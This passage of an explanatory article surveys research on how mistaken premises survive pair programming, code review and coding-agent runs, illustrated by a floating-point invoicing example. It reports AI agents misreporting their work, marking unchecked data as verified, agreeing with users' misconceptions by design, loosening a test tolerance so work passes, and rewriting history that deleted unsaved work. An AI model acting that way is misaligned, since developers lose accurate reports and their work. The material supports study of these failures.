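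Based on their results, they dispute both descriptions and propose a "tag team" instead, in which the partners play much more equal roles and the driver can hand over when the work gets tiring. In an earlier analysis by the same researchers, both partners contributed new information to more than 80% of the subtasks.

Chong and Hurlbutt came to a similar view in *The Social Dynamics of Pair Programming* after observing two start-up teams for four months. They found no consistent division of labour apart from the typing. Partners with similar expertise raised strategic questions at about the same rate.

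In one session, the navigator, referred to as Ben, told Anthony, the driver, who was typing, to add one to a value. Anthony pointed out that zero might need separate treatment, and within a few seconds Ben suggested a simpler version that worked in every case.

Objections came up in these pairs because both partners were thinking about the same small piece of code, not because one of them had the job of criticising. The pairs typed in short bursts and stopped to talk when they finished something or hit a difficulty, which gave each partner frequent chances to object.

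However, when one partner knew more about the task, that partner dominated the discussion. Whoever had the keyboard also had a smaller but consistent advantage in decisions. An expert who is typing quickly is therefore hard to challenge, even for a colleague sitting beside them.

### Why a partner stops objecting

In *Managing Power Gaps as an Element of Pair Programming Skill*, Ververs, Berger and Prechelt (2026) investigated sessions that went badly even though the partners seemed to understand each other. They studied recordings of 21 sessions with 22 developers at five German companies, and interviewed six other developers. They used grounded theory, which builds an explanation from close analysis of cases instead of testing one chosen in advance.

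Their explanation centres on the power gap, one partner's perception that the two have unequal opportunities to take part. It usually starts with a gap in knowledge and grows when the other partner lectures, makes demeaning remarks or takes over without asking. The partner who feels less powerful may then cut conversations short, or withdraw and stop asking questions, proposing ideas or challenging the other's proposals. Withdrawal also stops that partner from learning, so the knowledge gap can widen as the work goes on.

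In one session, a developer had to show a new colleague around the project, but the newcomer knew far more about Java. The first developer laughed off his mistakes, made fewer suggestions and eventually declined the keyboard because he was "at the limits of my knowledge". The newcomer once asked him what to call a new function, then ignored his answer and typed a different name. The first developer became more active again once the task was simpler and the newcomer proposed that they take turns, ten files each.

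A correct objection can also fail because of how a partner delivers it. Another pair was choosing a command for a test that compared two lists. One developer explained at length that a strict comparison was better because it also checks that data types match. His partner, tired of being lectured, changed the subject, scrolled through the options and chose the looser comparison. Ververs and colleagues think the strict one was more appropriate and that the partner didn't ask how to use it because he wanted to hide that he didn't know. The looser test could pass even if the program had stored a number as text.

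One interviewee said that supposed seniors were often the ones who couldn't admit to not knowing something. Another had learned from a partner's annoyance to fill gaps in understanding before asking anything new. Ververs and colleagues cite earlier research in which less experienced developers worried about slowing their partner down or looking stupid.

Pairs can disagree openly without any of this. Two developers in the study kept arguing about whether to put checks inside the code or in separate tests. They joked about it throughout and each gave way at times, but neither stopped objecting. Saying directly that a partner seems stressed, or that questions are welcome, can also help.

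The study is better evidence of how a partner can fall silent than of how often that happens, because it doesn't estimate how common power gaps are. The researchers also labelled behaviour as hierarchical only if the partner reacted as though it was, so the study can't show how often the same remark does no harm.

### Taking a contribution on trust

*From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots* (Welter, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) compared human pairs with individuals using GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as the developer types. Of the 19 computer science students who took part, 12 worked in six pairs and seven worked alone with Copilot. They had 45 minutes to fill in missing functions in a password manager of about 400 lines. Partners talked to each other, and Copilot users thought aloud.

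The researchers divided the talk into episodes, each beginning when someone needed or offered a piece of knowledge. An episode ended in assimilation if the person receiving the knowledge showed that they understood it, for example by restating it in their own words. It ended in trust if they accepted it without fully understanding it, with a remark like "If Copilot says so, it'll be right."

Human pairs had 210 episodes, or 35 per session, and Copilot users had 126, or 18 per session. The share of episodes that ended in trust was more than twice as high with Copilot. Because Copilot users had about half as many episodes per session, they seem to have taken things on trust about as many times per session as the human pairs, or slightly more. The human pairs also seem to have had many more conversations in which someone asked a question and got an answer they understood.

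Some of that difference comes from the tool. Copilot then ran on Codex, an early OpenAI model, and in practice the students could only wait for its next suggestion and couldn't easily ask it why, as a developer can with a current agent. People also say less when thinking aloud than when talking to someone. One person labelled all the episodes, and others spot-checked them. The study doesn't report how many of the trusted suggestions were wrong, so it measures uncritical acceptance but not the resulting harm.

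Talking also sidetracked the human pairs, which ended about one in eight of their episodes. Episodes with Copilot almost never ended this way.

Copilot also corrected some mistakes unprompted. Most of its users had never worked with the project's database library, and they forgot to add the commit statement that saves changes permanently. Copilot often included this statement in its suggestions. After seeing it in one function, participants realised that every other function that changed the database needed it too.

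These reminders worked without anyone having to object, because the right code appeared on the screen. But a wrong suggestion can spread the same way, since a student who copies a good commit statement into every function would presumably copy a bad one just as readily.

### When the assistant agrees with a mistake

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) tested how people's work changes when an assistant does or doesn't correct them. They asked 24 undergraduates with basic knowledge of machine learning to repair two programs, one that predicted people's incomes and one that predicted wine quality. Each program contained four planted errors. Each student used one chatbot for the first program and a different one for the second.

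Both chatbots used OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A separate model, which had the solutions, identified any misconception in the student's message and passed it to the chatbot. The researchers instructed one chatbot to agree with the student's beliefs. The other had no such instruction and usually corrected the mistake. The two were about equally accurate in tests on questions without a misconception.

The researchers scored each repaired program by F1, a measure of how well it finds the right cases without flagging wrong ones. They then calculated how much of the possible improvement each student achieved:

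improvement = (F1_student − F1_start) / (F1_best − F1_start)

For example, if the faulty program scored 0.4 and a fully repaired one 0.8, a student who reached 0.6 would have achieved 50% of the possible improvement. Students averaged 49% with the less agreeable chatbot and 5% with the agreeable one. The 5% figure was not reliably better than no improvement.

The students asked both chatbots mistaken questions at similar rates and relied on the answers about equally. But they spent 47% of their working time following unhelpful advice with the agreeable chatbot, compared with 3% with the other. One student asked a question based on a misconception, received irrelevant code that seemed to confirm it, and spent several exchanges trying to get the code to run, later saying "I was lost".

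Students also rated their confidence in 12 statements about each program before and after using the chatbot. When their original belief was wrong, only the less agreeable chatbot significantly improved their ratings. Neither chatbot significantly changed their confidence in beliefs that were already right, which suggests that an assistant can correct people without making them doubt what they already had right. However, the effect was mainly on confidence, as the number of correct beliefs didn't differ significantly between the two chatbots.

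Half the students saw no difference between the chatbots, and another five noticed only differences such as formatting or tone. The remaining seven described something like agreeableness or a lack of alternative ideas. Students rated the two chatbots as similarly helpful and reliable, but sensed that their programs had improved more with the less agreeable one. Some blamed their own questions for the agreeable chatbot's poor answers. A developer who waits to feel misled before questioning an assistant will probably not notice when it agrees too much.

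Even an accurate correction didn't always work. One student believed that the income program couldn't be overfitting (learning the quirks of its training data) because it used only six features. The less agreeable chatbot told the student this was wrong, but the student ignored the correction and later rated the chatbot less reliable because of it.

The gap between 49% and 5% probably overstates what a more critical assistant could achieve in ordinary work. The assistant in this experiment had help from a model that had the answers. The students also wrote down their theories first, and the researchers encouraged them to ask about those theories, so mistaken ideas came up more often than they otherwise might have. The experiment does show that a correction can matter a lot when a novice starts with the wrong idea and the assistant has the information to fix it.

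### When a challenge is likely to work

A challenge can stop a bad suggestion only if someone sees the suggestion before it becomes hard to change, knows enough to doubt it, says so, and gets the other person to consider the objection. A good human pair makes all of this fairly easy because both partners follow the same few lines of code and stop often enough for doubts to come up naturally.

An agent session lacks most of those pauses. The agent may take hundreds of steps between the developer's approval of the plan and the final report. A developer who has skimmed the plan and isn't watching the run has no equivalent of Anthony's remark about zero. The agent also does nearly all the typing and often knows more about the programming language, the two advantages that made human partners hard to challenge. A developer could easily withdraw as the first developer did with the newcomer, though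 none of these studies tested this with agents.

Some social obstacles should matter less with an agent, because a developer can ask it a basic question without looking stupid in front of a colleague and interrupt it without being rude. The agent has no embarrassment to avoid, but agents still sometimes don't state their disagreement. Either side may also lack the relevant knowledge. The developer may not know how binary fractions round, and the agent may not have access to a rule that a colleague never wrote down.

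The developer and the agent can also share a mistake. If the developer suggested floating-point numbers and the agent agreed, neither has a reason to question them until something goes wrong. A human partner who joined halfway through might ask why a bill was a cent short, because they hadn't already accepted an explanation.

Developers could restore some of the pauses by telling the agent to stop and ask before it changes a test's expected answer or widens its tolerance. Stopping at every failed test would be too disruptive, because agents fail tests all the time as they work, but these changes are much rarer. With this rule, the developer in the invoicing run would have seen $51.03 next to the expected $51.04 before the agent built the monthly report.

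## What code review catches and what it misses

A code reviewer usually sees work after it is finished, whereas a pair programmer can object while a colleague is still typing. One or more colleagues read the submitted change, then approve it, ask questions or request revisions before it goes into the project's main code.

Code review grew out of formal inspection, a procedure Michael Fagan set out in 1976 in which a group went through the work line by line in meetings. Fagan's groups inspected designs as well as code, so they could reject an idea before anyone had built on it. But the meetings were long and hard to schedule. Most teams now use modern code review, in which a tool shows reviewers the changed lines and they comment on them when convenient. Modern code review doesn't include a design review, though some teams still hold one separately.

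### What reviewers find

*Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) compared what people at Microsoft wanted from review with what they got. Of 873 programmers who answered a survey, 44% gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code. But only 78 of the 570 review comments in the study's sample (14%) were about defects. Most of these pointed out small slips in logic, such as an overlooked corner case, and only six concerned high-level problems. Twice as many comments (29%) suggested cleaner or more readable code.

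The interviews suggest that reviewers who don't know why a change was made can spot untidy lines but miss deeper faults. One senior developer said the hardest part of a review was "understanding the reason of the change", and others agreed. Another had seen reviewers comment on formatting and miss faults in how the software organised its data. Most of the programmers surveyed said that reviewers who already knew the files gave deeper comments.

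*What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) classifies 759 findings from nine reviews at a software company and 23 by students. About three-quarters were maintainability defects, which make code harder to understand or change but don't affect what it does now. Functional defects, which can make the program fail, accounted for about 20% of the findings at the company and 13% among the students. The programmers had already tested their code before review, so they had probably removed the most obvious functional errors. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* reports a similar 75:25 split among more than 1,400 changes that developers made during review in two projects.

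Maintainability defects matter because they can slow later changes. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an experiment that compared two systems with the same behaviour but different structure. Adding a feature to the worse-structured system took 28% longer, and fixing errors in it took 36% longer. The experiment predates coding agents, and SlopCodeBench has no direct comparison of this kind.

Reviewers at the company also occasionally challenged the design, saying that the code needed a new class or a different approach, even though the company had held design reviews before coding began. The students found fewer design problems, perhaps because their small programs had fewer to find. Code review can therefore catch a bad design decision, but this seems to require a reviewer who knows the system well.

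Reviewed code also tends to have fewer problems later. In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) studied coverage, the share of changes that anyone reviewed, and participation, how involved the reviewers were, in three large open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK. A longer version, *An empirical study of the impact of modern code review practices* (2016), adds reviewer expertise and reports that coverage, participation and expertise were all significantly linked with software quality. This supports careful review over quick approval, but it is a correlation, and teams that review carefully probably also test carefully.

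None of these studies planted errors in the code, so their results show which errors reviewers found but not what share they missed. Six comments about high-level problems would be a good result if the changes contained seven such problems, but a poor one if they contained sixty.

### How a false premise gets through

A reviewer who looks only at the changed lines can check whether they fit the surrounding code, follow the project's conventions and handle unusual inputs. But if the surrounding code is based on a false assumption, new code that fits it will look correct. In the invoicing service, a reviewer of the discount calculation would see that it takes a floating-point price, as the interface requires, and rounds the result to the cent. The reviewer could approve the change without seeing the earlier one that created the floating-point column.

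Passing tests falsely reassure reviewers if the agent has fitted them to the same bad premise as the code. A description of the change can help if it explains why the author chose this approach as well as what changed. But an agent that has accepted a premise without checking it will probably give that premise as the reason.

It would be better to review the design before the code. Mäntylä and Lassenius found only one earlier study that compared design reviews and code reviews by type of defect, and in that study design reviews found more high-level defects. For a coding agent, the nearest equivalent to a design review is a review of the plan, although Felder and colleagues found that this can become routine approval.

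### When an agent wrote the code

Reviewers' habits may change as they see more of an agent's work. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests on GitHub during the first seven months of 2025. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the earlier half of each person's history to 36.8% in the later half. When the researchers divided the reviews into tenths by experience, comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth to 0.79 in the last, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%.

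Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, meaning that people inspect less after many uneventful reviews. But the code may also have improved. All four of the main agents were updated in 2025, and the study didn't measure code quality. The drop in comments fits both explanations, because reviewers also write less when they find fewer problems.

The researchers tried to separate the effect of reviewers' experience from the passage of time, and found that experience predicted approval much better than time did. This is some evidence that better code isn't the whole explanation, but each reviewer gained experience as the months passed, so the two effects are hard to separate. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. That would also be true if only the agents'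 code had improved.

The typical wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. This includes all the time from submission to review, so the increase may only mean that reviewers had longer queues. Reviewers also varied a lot around the averages, and 28% of them became less approving.

People reviewing agent-written code less often begin by asking questions to understand the change, and this difference may matter more for false premises. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, up to November 2025, using a language model to sort the first comment in each by purpose. Questions meant to understand the change, such as why the author had removed a component, made up 31% of people's opening comments on human-written code but only 17% on agent-written code.

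Asking why a change was made is one of the best ways to expose a bad premise, so a drop of almost half in such questions is worrying. It may be a sensible response to unhelpful answers, though. In one conversation, a reviewer asked an agent to split up a change, and the agent offered to open a separate pull request. When the reviewer asked where it was, the agent said it couldn't create one. The reviewer eventually asked it to mention that limitation before making such offers.

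### Agents as reviewers

Agents also review code, but they rarely ask the author for reasons. In Zhong and colleagues' data, more than 95% of agents' opening comments reported a defect or suggested an improvement. Most named a weakness and proposed a fix without asking a question. Such a comment would expose an author's false premise only if the agent had already recognized it as false.

Developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from agents and 56.5% of those from human reviewers. Agents made far more suggestions (88,011 against 25,673), so these rates imply that developers adopted about 14,600 from agents and 14,500 from people. Developers also had about 73,000 unadopted agent suggestions to read or ignore. The adopted agent suggestions weren't always improvements, and they increased the size and complexity of the code more than people's did.

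*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more favorable response than Zhong and colleagues found. It covers 54,713 comments by three agents in 341 Python projects. Developers resolved 72.9% of the comments from GitHub Copilot, 67.2% from Cursor and 54.8% from Codex. But GitHub counts a comment as resolved when someone marks the discussion as finished, even if no code changed. Zhong and colleagues counted a suggestion as adopted only if similar code ended up in the project. The two results are therefore compatible, and Zhong and colleagues' lower figure is a better guide to how often an agent's suggestion changed the code.

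Developers left 15,652 comments unresolved and replied to only 1,056 of them. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 of these discussions, all with replies from the author of the change, and sorted them by what the developer had said:

| Developer's response | Discussions |
|---|---|
| Accepted the comment but didn't mark it resolved | 114 |
| The code is like this on purpose | 112 |
| The suggestion is wrong | 67 |
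| Disputed or questioned the comment | 39 |
| Needs more discussion | 36 |
| Passed the work to an agent or a colleague | 31 |
| Will deal with it later | 25 |
| An acceptable trade-off | 19 |
| The code already handles this | 12 |
| Not worth the effort | 11 |
| Other | 4 |

Most of the 67 wrong suggestions in the study were false alarms or factual errors, and in four cases the agent invented something about the code.

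The 112 replies that called the code intentional are harder to interpret. In one case, the agent suggested a different approach to logging, and the developer explained that the code was meant to send the logs elsewhere. The agent had missed the code's purpose, as agents often do when nobody has written it down. But a developer who had suggested floating-point numbers for money would also say that the column type was intentional. The researchers did not record whether the developers were right, so some of the 112 comments may have been valid challenges to a bad premise. Experienced contributors gave 81 of the replies. They usually know the project best, but they may also have made the decision being challenged.

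Monperrus argues in *The End of Code Review* that coding agents are now capable enough to make human review unnecessary. Much of the evidence on what people find in reviews supports this view, because agents can look for untidy code and small logical errors without getting tired. The argument is less convincing for decisions that depend on what a customer wants or on an unwritten rule. Zhong and colleagues' data end in 2025, and newer models may well ask better questions, but a model can't discover an unwritten rule by reading the code more carefully.

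### Adding a critic

An agent's review can be wrong, so *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) adds a second agent to check it. The main agent writes a plan or some code. A reviewer agent then looks for mistakes, and a critic agent checks whether each reported mistake is real and whether the reviewer missed any. The reviewer and critic exchange comments for up to five rounds, during which nobody edits the work. The main agent then makes the changes they agreed on, and the process repeats until the reviewer and critic immediately agree that there is nothing to fix.

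Under the written instructions, the agents review a plan before the main agent carries it out, and the code before the main agent commits it. Qiu and Gill measured the finished code and the quality of code reviews, but not the effect of reviewing the plan alone.

Every role used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. The table compares the paper's method with simpler ones on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, and on SWE-bench Verified. MARS is an earlier method in which three reviewers work separately and a fourth agent combines their reports.

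| Method | LiveCodeBench (105 tasks) | Hard tasks (of 57) | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 77% | 35 | 71.6% |
| The model criticises its own code | 77% | 35 | not tested |
| One reviewer | 77% | 36 | not tested |
| Two separate reviewers | 75% | 34 | not tested |
| MARS | 82% | 39 | 72.6% |
| Reviewer and critic | 87% | 43 | 75.2% |

On SWE-bench Verified, the main agent solved 18 more of the 500 tasks with a reviewer and a critic than with no review, but the system processed about 4.5 times as much text. The results are promising, but they don't show that the critic caused the improvement, because the agent could revise its code only once with one or two reviewers, whereas with a reviewer and a critic it could keep revising until they found nothing wrong. A fairer test would allow the same number of revisions with a single reviewer.

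In one SWE-bench task, Matplotlib lost some display settings when a user cleared a chart. Without review, the agent wrote 45 lines to restore the settings afterwards, and MARS led to a similar patch. Both failed the hidden tests. In the third run, the reviewer at first made the same mistake, but the critic pointed it out. The main agent then changed the code that was deleting the settings, and its patch of about 20 lines passed.

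Another task was only to add an option for header rows to a table writer, but during plan review the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called a certain function separately. The critic did not reject the question. The main agent added code to handle that case, which made it fail a task it had solved without review. A reviewer's objection can therefore become an accepted bad suggestion too, and the main agent needs to check it like any other suggestion.

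The critic also withdrew objections too easily. Qiu and Gill scored how well the agents' comments matched those of human reviewers on 100 real pull requests. The reviewer and critic together got an F1 score of 0.457, lower than the 0.495 for a reviewer alone. In one case, the critic raised a real bug, the reviewer confidently dismissed it without citing any code, and the critic withdrew the objection. Qiu and Gill call this false consensus. A developer who sees the two agents agree may mistake that for independent confirmation.

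They then changed the instructions so that the critic had to say whether it could cite code against the reviewer's claim. If the critic had only a doubt, the reviewer had to find code that settled the matter. The score rose to 0.533, the highest of any method they tested. This may overstate the benefit, because they tested the solution on the same pull requests in which they had found the problem. They also used the human reviewers' comments as the right answers, so a comment questioning a premise that those reviewers had all accepted would count against the agent.

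### Does the reviewing model share the author's mistake?

When an agent reviews agent-written code, the code is usually its own. In 94% of the 928 such conversations that Zhong and colleagues found, the same agent wrote and reviewed the code.

A reviewer that sees the author's conversation also sees the reasons that persuaded the author. Starting a new conversation removes those reasons. Konstantinou and colleagues found that a model's tests caught more faults when it wrote them without seeing the faulty program. But a fresh start doesn't always help. In Qiu and Gill's experiment, a separate reviewer solved only one more hard task than the model did by criticising its own code.

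The reviewer may also miss the coding agent's mistakes because both are the same model. But the critic in the Matplotlib task did catch an error that another copy of the model had just made. A model from a different company might catch more, but Qiu and Gill didn't test one.

As with tests, neither a new conversation nor a different model helps if the mistake is in the request. Qiu and Gill's method gives the reviewer and the critic the original request word for word, but none of their experiments included a request with a false premise. The results from XYEval suggest that reviewing agents would often accept such a request, although the agents it tested were writing code, not reviewing it.

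The developer could tell the reviewer about the design choice and separately state the result it has to produce. For example, the developer could say that the service stores money as floating-point numbers and that a charge of 1.005 must round to 1.01, then ask for evidence that the code does this. The reviewer would know that the choice was deliberate and still have a reason to run the line of Python that shows it doesn't work. This is more practical than hiding the choice, which would probably lead the reviewer to object to many sound decisions as well, like the agents whose comments met with "it's like this on purpose".

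## Finding the source of an error during a run and undoing it

Suppose the developer of the invoicing service notices that a bill came to $51.03 instead of $51.04. Someone still has to trace the missing cent back to the column type, then change everything the agent built on it, including the test that now allows an error of one cent. Noticing an error, locating its source and removing its effects are separate tasks, and an agent can succeed at one and fail at the next.

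Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, tested these tasks separately. They collected 129 mistakes that agents had made while using software tools, such as switching on roaming for the wrong phone line. They then restored the situation just after each mistake and had up to 12 models continue from there, with four levels of help:

| Help given to the model | Runs that corrected the error (of 1,437) |
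|---|---|
| None | 28 |
| A notice that an earlier action was wrong | 33 |
| The location of the wrong action | 33 |
| A description of the error and guidance on repairing it | 151 |

Most models gained almost nothing from learning where the error was, even though they could read the faulty step in the conversation. GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest model tested, was the exception. On phone-support and banking tasks, it corrected 24% of errors without help, 29% with a notice, 37% with the location and 42% with repair guidance.

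The low totals understate how well the models did, because 15 of the errors were impossible to fix and the researchers knew of no fix for another 57. But the guidance described a working repair whenever the researchers had one, which left the models less to work out themselves. These also weren't coding tasks, where a test might have exposed the error. Still, a developer who tells an agent "step 3 was wrong" should probably also explain what was wrong with it and what has to change.

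### Evidence that agents ignore

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs by teams of agents to see where errors began and whether anything in the run contradicted them. The median error began 18% of the way through the run. Most of the runs contained evidence against the error that no agent acted on. Usually no agent mentioned the evidence, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent that was supposed to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

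Noticing a problem didn't lead to a full repair in any of these runs. Agents responded to trouble in 34 of them, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but the new plan typically changed the next action and kept the false belief behind it. This is partly because the researchers studied only failed runs, so a team that noticed its error and fixed it would rarely have been in the sample.

Claude did all the annotation, and no person checked a sample of its records. People labelled the decisive step in 88 of the runs, and Claude placed the start of the error within one step of that label in 59% of them. Those runs were attempts at general research questions, so most of the evidence isn't about coding.

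Coding agents get more help from their environment, because a failed test or a crash is hard to overlook. Rahman and colleagues found that agents missed the first mistake in their own reasoning in 76% of the SWE-bench runs that contained one, although most of those runs still succeeded. Across all the tasks they studied, agents caught a mistake in only about one run in seven when nothing was visibly broken. For example, a floating-point column that stores 19.99 and returns 19.99 appears to work. Even a visible error doesn't always help. Zhao and colleagues found that agents responded to an error signal before recovery became impossible in only 37% of the failed runs they studied.

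### What developers notice in real sessions

In practice, the developer is often the one who objects. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions from September 2024 to April 2026, across 1,639 code repositories. They used GPT-5.4 to identify 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or complained about its work. Two people checked a sample of 200 and judged 93% genuine.

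The table shows what went wrong and how each problem's share of the episodes changed between February 2025 and April 2026. An episode can count under more than one heading.

| Problem | Share of episodes | Change in share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% | Rose |
| It misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | No clear trend |
| It misreported its own work | 22.6% | Rose |
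| It wrote faulty code | 17.8% | Fell |
| It misdiagnosed the project or the bug | 11.6% | Fell |
| It did more than the developer asked | 10.2% | Fell |
| It ran a malformed command or tool call | 2.9% | No clear trend |

The misdiagnoses most closely resemble a bad premise about the cause of a problem. In 41% of them, the agent acted before gathering enough information, for example by blaming a cache for a build failure caused by one specific file.

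The number of episodes per developer message fell over the period, so agents may be misreporting their work no more often than before, even though false reports now make up a larger share of developers' complaints. But false reports make errors especially hard to detect, because a developer who is told that the tests passed has less reason to check the work.

The logs show how the problem was resolved in only 1,504 episodes. In 91.5% of these, the agent fixed it after the developer objected, in 5.5% the developer took over, and in 3.0% the agent corrected itself. Tang and colleagues counted only problems that a developer objected to, so the 3.0% leaves out every error that an agent caught before the developer commented and doesn't measure how often agents notice their own mistakes.

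The study also misses errors that the developer shares. A developer who suggested floating-point numbers wouldn't complain when the agent used them, so the invoicing session would look trouble-free until a customer queried a bill.

### Why early errors are hard to locate

In *TrajAudit*, Wang, Xie and Huo (2026) tested how well a model can find the source of a failure in a coding run. They assembled 102 failed runs averaging about 52 steps, and people marked the earliest decisive error in each, meaning the first step where a different choice would have let the run succeed. Their tool makes a first guess from the failed test, hides most of the long outputs in the record, and lets a model reopen any of them.

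The tool named the exact step in 52.0% of runs, compared with 30.4% for the best earlier methods. It was right for 54% to 57% of errors in the middle of a run, depending on the model, but for only 19% to 26% of errors in the first fifth. When it was wrong, it named a step that was too late in 81% of cases, by an average of 14.5 steps.

When an error occurs in the middle of a run, a reader can compare the sound steps with the unsound ones. For example, the agent might read the right function and reproduce the bug, then edit the wrong line. If the error is in the opening plan, there are few or no sound steps to compare with. In the invoicing service, the interface matches the schema and the discount calculation matches the interface, so the agent never seems to change course. The first odd event is the failed test four steps after the schema. A reader looking for where the run went wrong would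 probably pick that step, or the widened tolerance that followed it.

Finding the error while the agent is still working should be harder, because an agent in mid-run doesn't have the benchmark's failed test, which TrajAudit started from. Without the first guess based on that test, TrajAudit's accuracy fell to 34.3%. Rahman and colleagues gave six frontier models only the record of the run, and each found the first mistake in fewer than a third of runs. They also trained a small model for this job, and it did better than the much larger general models, so the difficulty may not be permanent.

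When a diagnosis like this is wrong, it tends to point to a step after the actual error, so the developer should also check the earlier steps, starting with the plan. The developer may remember what they suggested, which is an advantage over any model.

### When going back replays the error

Many harnesses can return a run to a saved state, which is a stored copy of the files or the conversation. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, restoring the agent's state to just before the error would have been enough to undo the mistake in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would have repeated the error.

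A saved state contains the assumptions the agent was using when the harness saved it. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) describes this problem in snapshots that are technically consistent but contain a plan with outdated assumptions. If the developer restores the invoicing project to the moment after they approved the plan, the agent will read "amount column of type `double`" and create the same column again. Restoring an earlier state doesn't help if the suggestion was in the developer's first message, because every saved state after that message includes it.

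The figure of 35 runs is the annotating model's judgment, and nobody tested it by restoring the runs and trying again. Patel, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran that kind of experiment on coding tasks in *PAUSE*. They restored failed SWE-bench Verified runs to a point shortly before the agent first edited the source code. A planner model read the record up to about that point and wrote a repair plan, and the original agent continued with it. Of the 223 runs, 79 (35.4%) then succeeded. Some of the 79 would probably have succeeded on a second attempt without a new plan, because agents' results vary between attempts.

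In 500 runs by one model, the first edit to the source code typically came 60% of the way through, after a long investigation. Resuming from that point kept the investigation and used 33% to 41% fewer tokens than starting again.

Wang, Xie and Huo got a much higher success rate when people supplied the correction. To check their labels, they replaced the faulty step in 30 of the failed runs with a corrected one and let the agent continue, and all 30 runs succeeded. The late corrections described earlier, made just before the agent submitted its patch, seldom led to a patch that passed every test. Correcting an error at its source may well work better than correcting it at the end, but the two groups of runs weren't equally hard. The 30 came from a set limited to runs with exactly one failed test, and the people who corrected them had already worked out what went wrong.

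Some actions can't be reversed from any saved state. Dokme and colleagues traced 30 runs state by state, and in nine they could find the exact moment when repair became impossible, which was always the mistaken action itself. Such damage seems to be rare in ordinary coding sessions, where Tang and colleagues found only 11 episodes of it. In some, the agent had rewritten a project's history and deleted work that the developer hadn't saved.

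### Correct fixes that agents overwrite

Agents sometimes undo the wrong thing. In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a method called TRAJEVAL to compare 16,758 runs with the reference solutions. The more capable models usually found the right place in the code even when they failed. In two of the three harnesses, 60% to 69% of their failed runs were ones where they edited the right functions but still produced an incorrect patch.

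Kim and colleagues then sorted 914 failures of this kind from one harness. In 29.1%, the agent had edited the right file at least three times, but none of those edits lasted to the end. In another 10.6% (97 runs), it had written something close to the correct fix and later overwritten or spoiled it. In five of those 97 runs, the agent had produced the exact reference solution.

One of the five was working on a Django bug in which the program tried to check the length of a text field that had no maximum length. The agent added the missing condition, which fully fixed the bug. Fourteen steps later it tried to make the same change again, replaced a larger block of code than necessary, and deleted an unrelated line that the field depended on.

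When Kim and colleagues submitted the five lost patches to the benchmark, all of them passed. They suggest saving a copy of the code whenever it passes the tests, so that a later edit can't destroy it. This is sensible, but five runs out of 914 is a small gain, and even recovering all 30 exact or nearly exact fixes would raise it to only about 3%. The five patches also passed tests that an agent normally can't see. An agent would have to rely on the project's existing tests and its own. In the invoicing service, those tests pass with the floating-point column in place, so saving on every pass would preserve the error too.

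### Undoing the floating-point column

The developer could take the five steps below to remove the bad premise from the invoicing service. None of these studies tested the whole procedure, and some steps have much better support than others.

1. State the premise as a claim that someone can test, such as "floating-point amounts round correctly to the cent". One line of Python, `round(1.005, 2)`, disproves it. The evidence for this step is indirect. Models in *SecondChance* repaired far more errors when they got a description of the error along with repair guidance, but the experiment didn't separate the two. A failed check is also the sort of evidence that the gate tested on CAVE-Bench requires before an agent can undo verified work.

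2. List everything that depends on the premise. Here that means the column, the interface's parameters, the discount calculation, the stored totals, the monthly report and the one-cent tolerance in the tests. The list should also include the line in the plan and any summary or handoff note that repeats it. Searching the code for `double` and `float` would find most of these but not the tolerance, which needn't contain either word. No study here measured whether such a list helps. There is some evidence that it's needed, because in 85 of the 95 runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* the error had spread from one kind of record to another, such as from an agent's notes to a message.

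3. Copy the test that expected $51.04 somewhere safe, then return to the last saved state before the agent created the column. Both the files and the conversation have to go back. If only the files do, the agent can still read its own agreement to use floating point. *PAUSE* and the 30 corrected runs in *TrajAudit* support going back with a correction in hand, but not going back alone. For a premise that affects only one function, it's probably quicker to fix the function. *HerAgent* (2026), a harness for setting up software environments, works this way, trying a local repair first and rolling back only when the evidence points to an earlier step.

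4. Correct the plan before the agent continues. The new line should specify a decimal type and half-up rounding, and give the reason, so that a later agent doesn't switch back. If the original suggestion is in the developer's first message, it's safer to start a new conversation with the corrected request. *PAUSE* provides direct evidence that a new plan can rescue a failed run, though its plans came from a model and not a developer. The agent may also ignore the correction. In *Wink* (2026), a study of correcting coding agents during a run, this happened in 37% of the runs that didn't recover. The developer should therefore look at the new schema before the agent builds on it.

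5. Rerun the work with a test that doesn't assume the premise. The developer can calculate the expected amounts by hand from the rounding rule: 1.005 becomes 1.01, 10% off $1.15 leaves $1.04, and the bill is $51.04 with no tolerance. The test should fail on the old version. This step has good support from the research on agents' tests described earlier. The test should also stay in place until the end of the run, because corrections don't always last. In one group of tasks in *SecondChance*, 13 of the 84 runs that corrected the error with the help of repair guidance later undid the correction.

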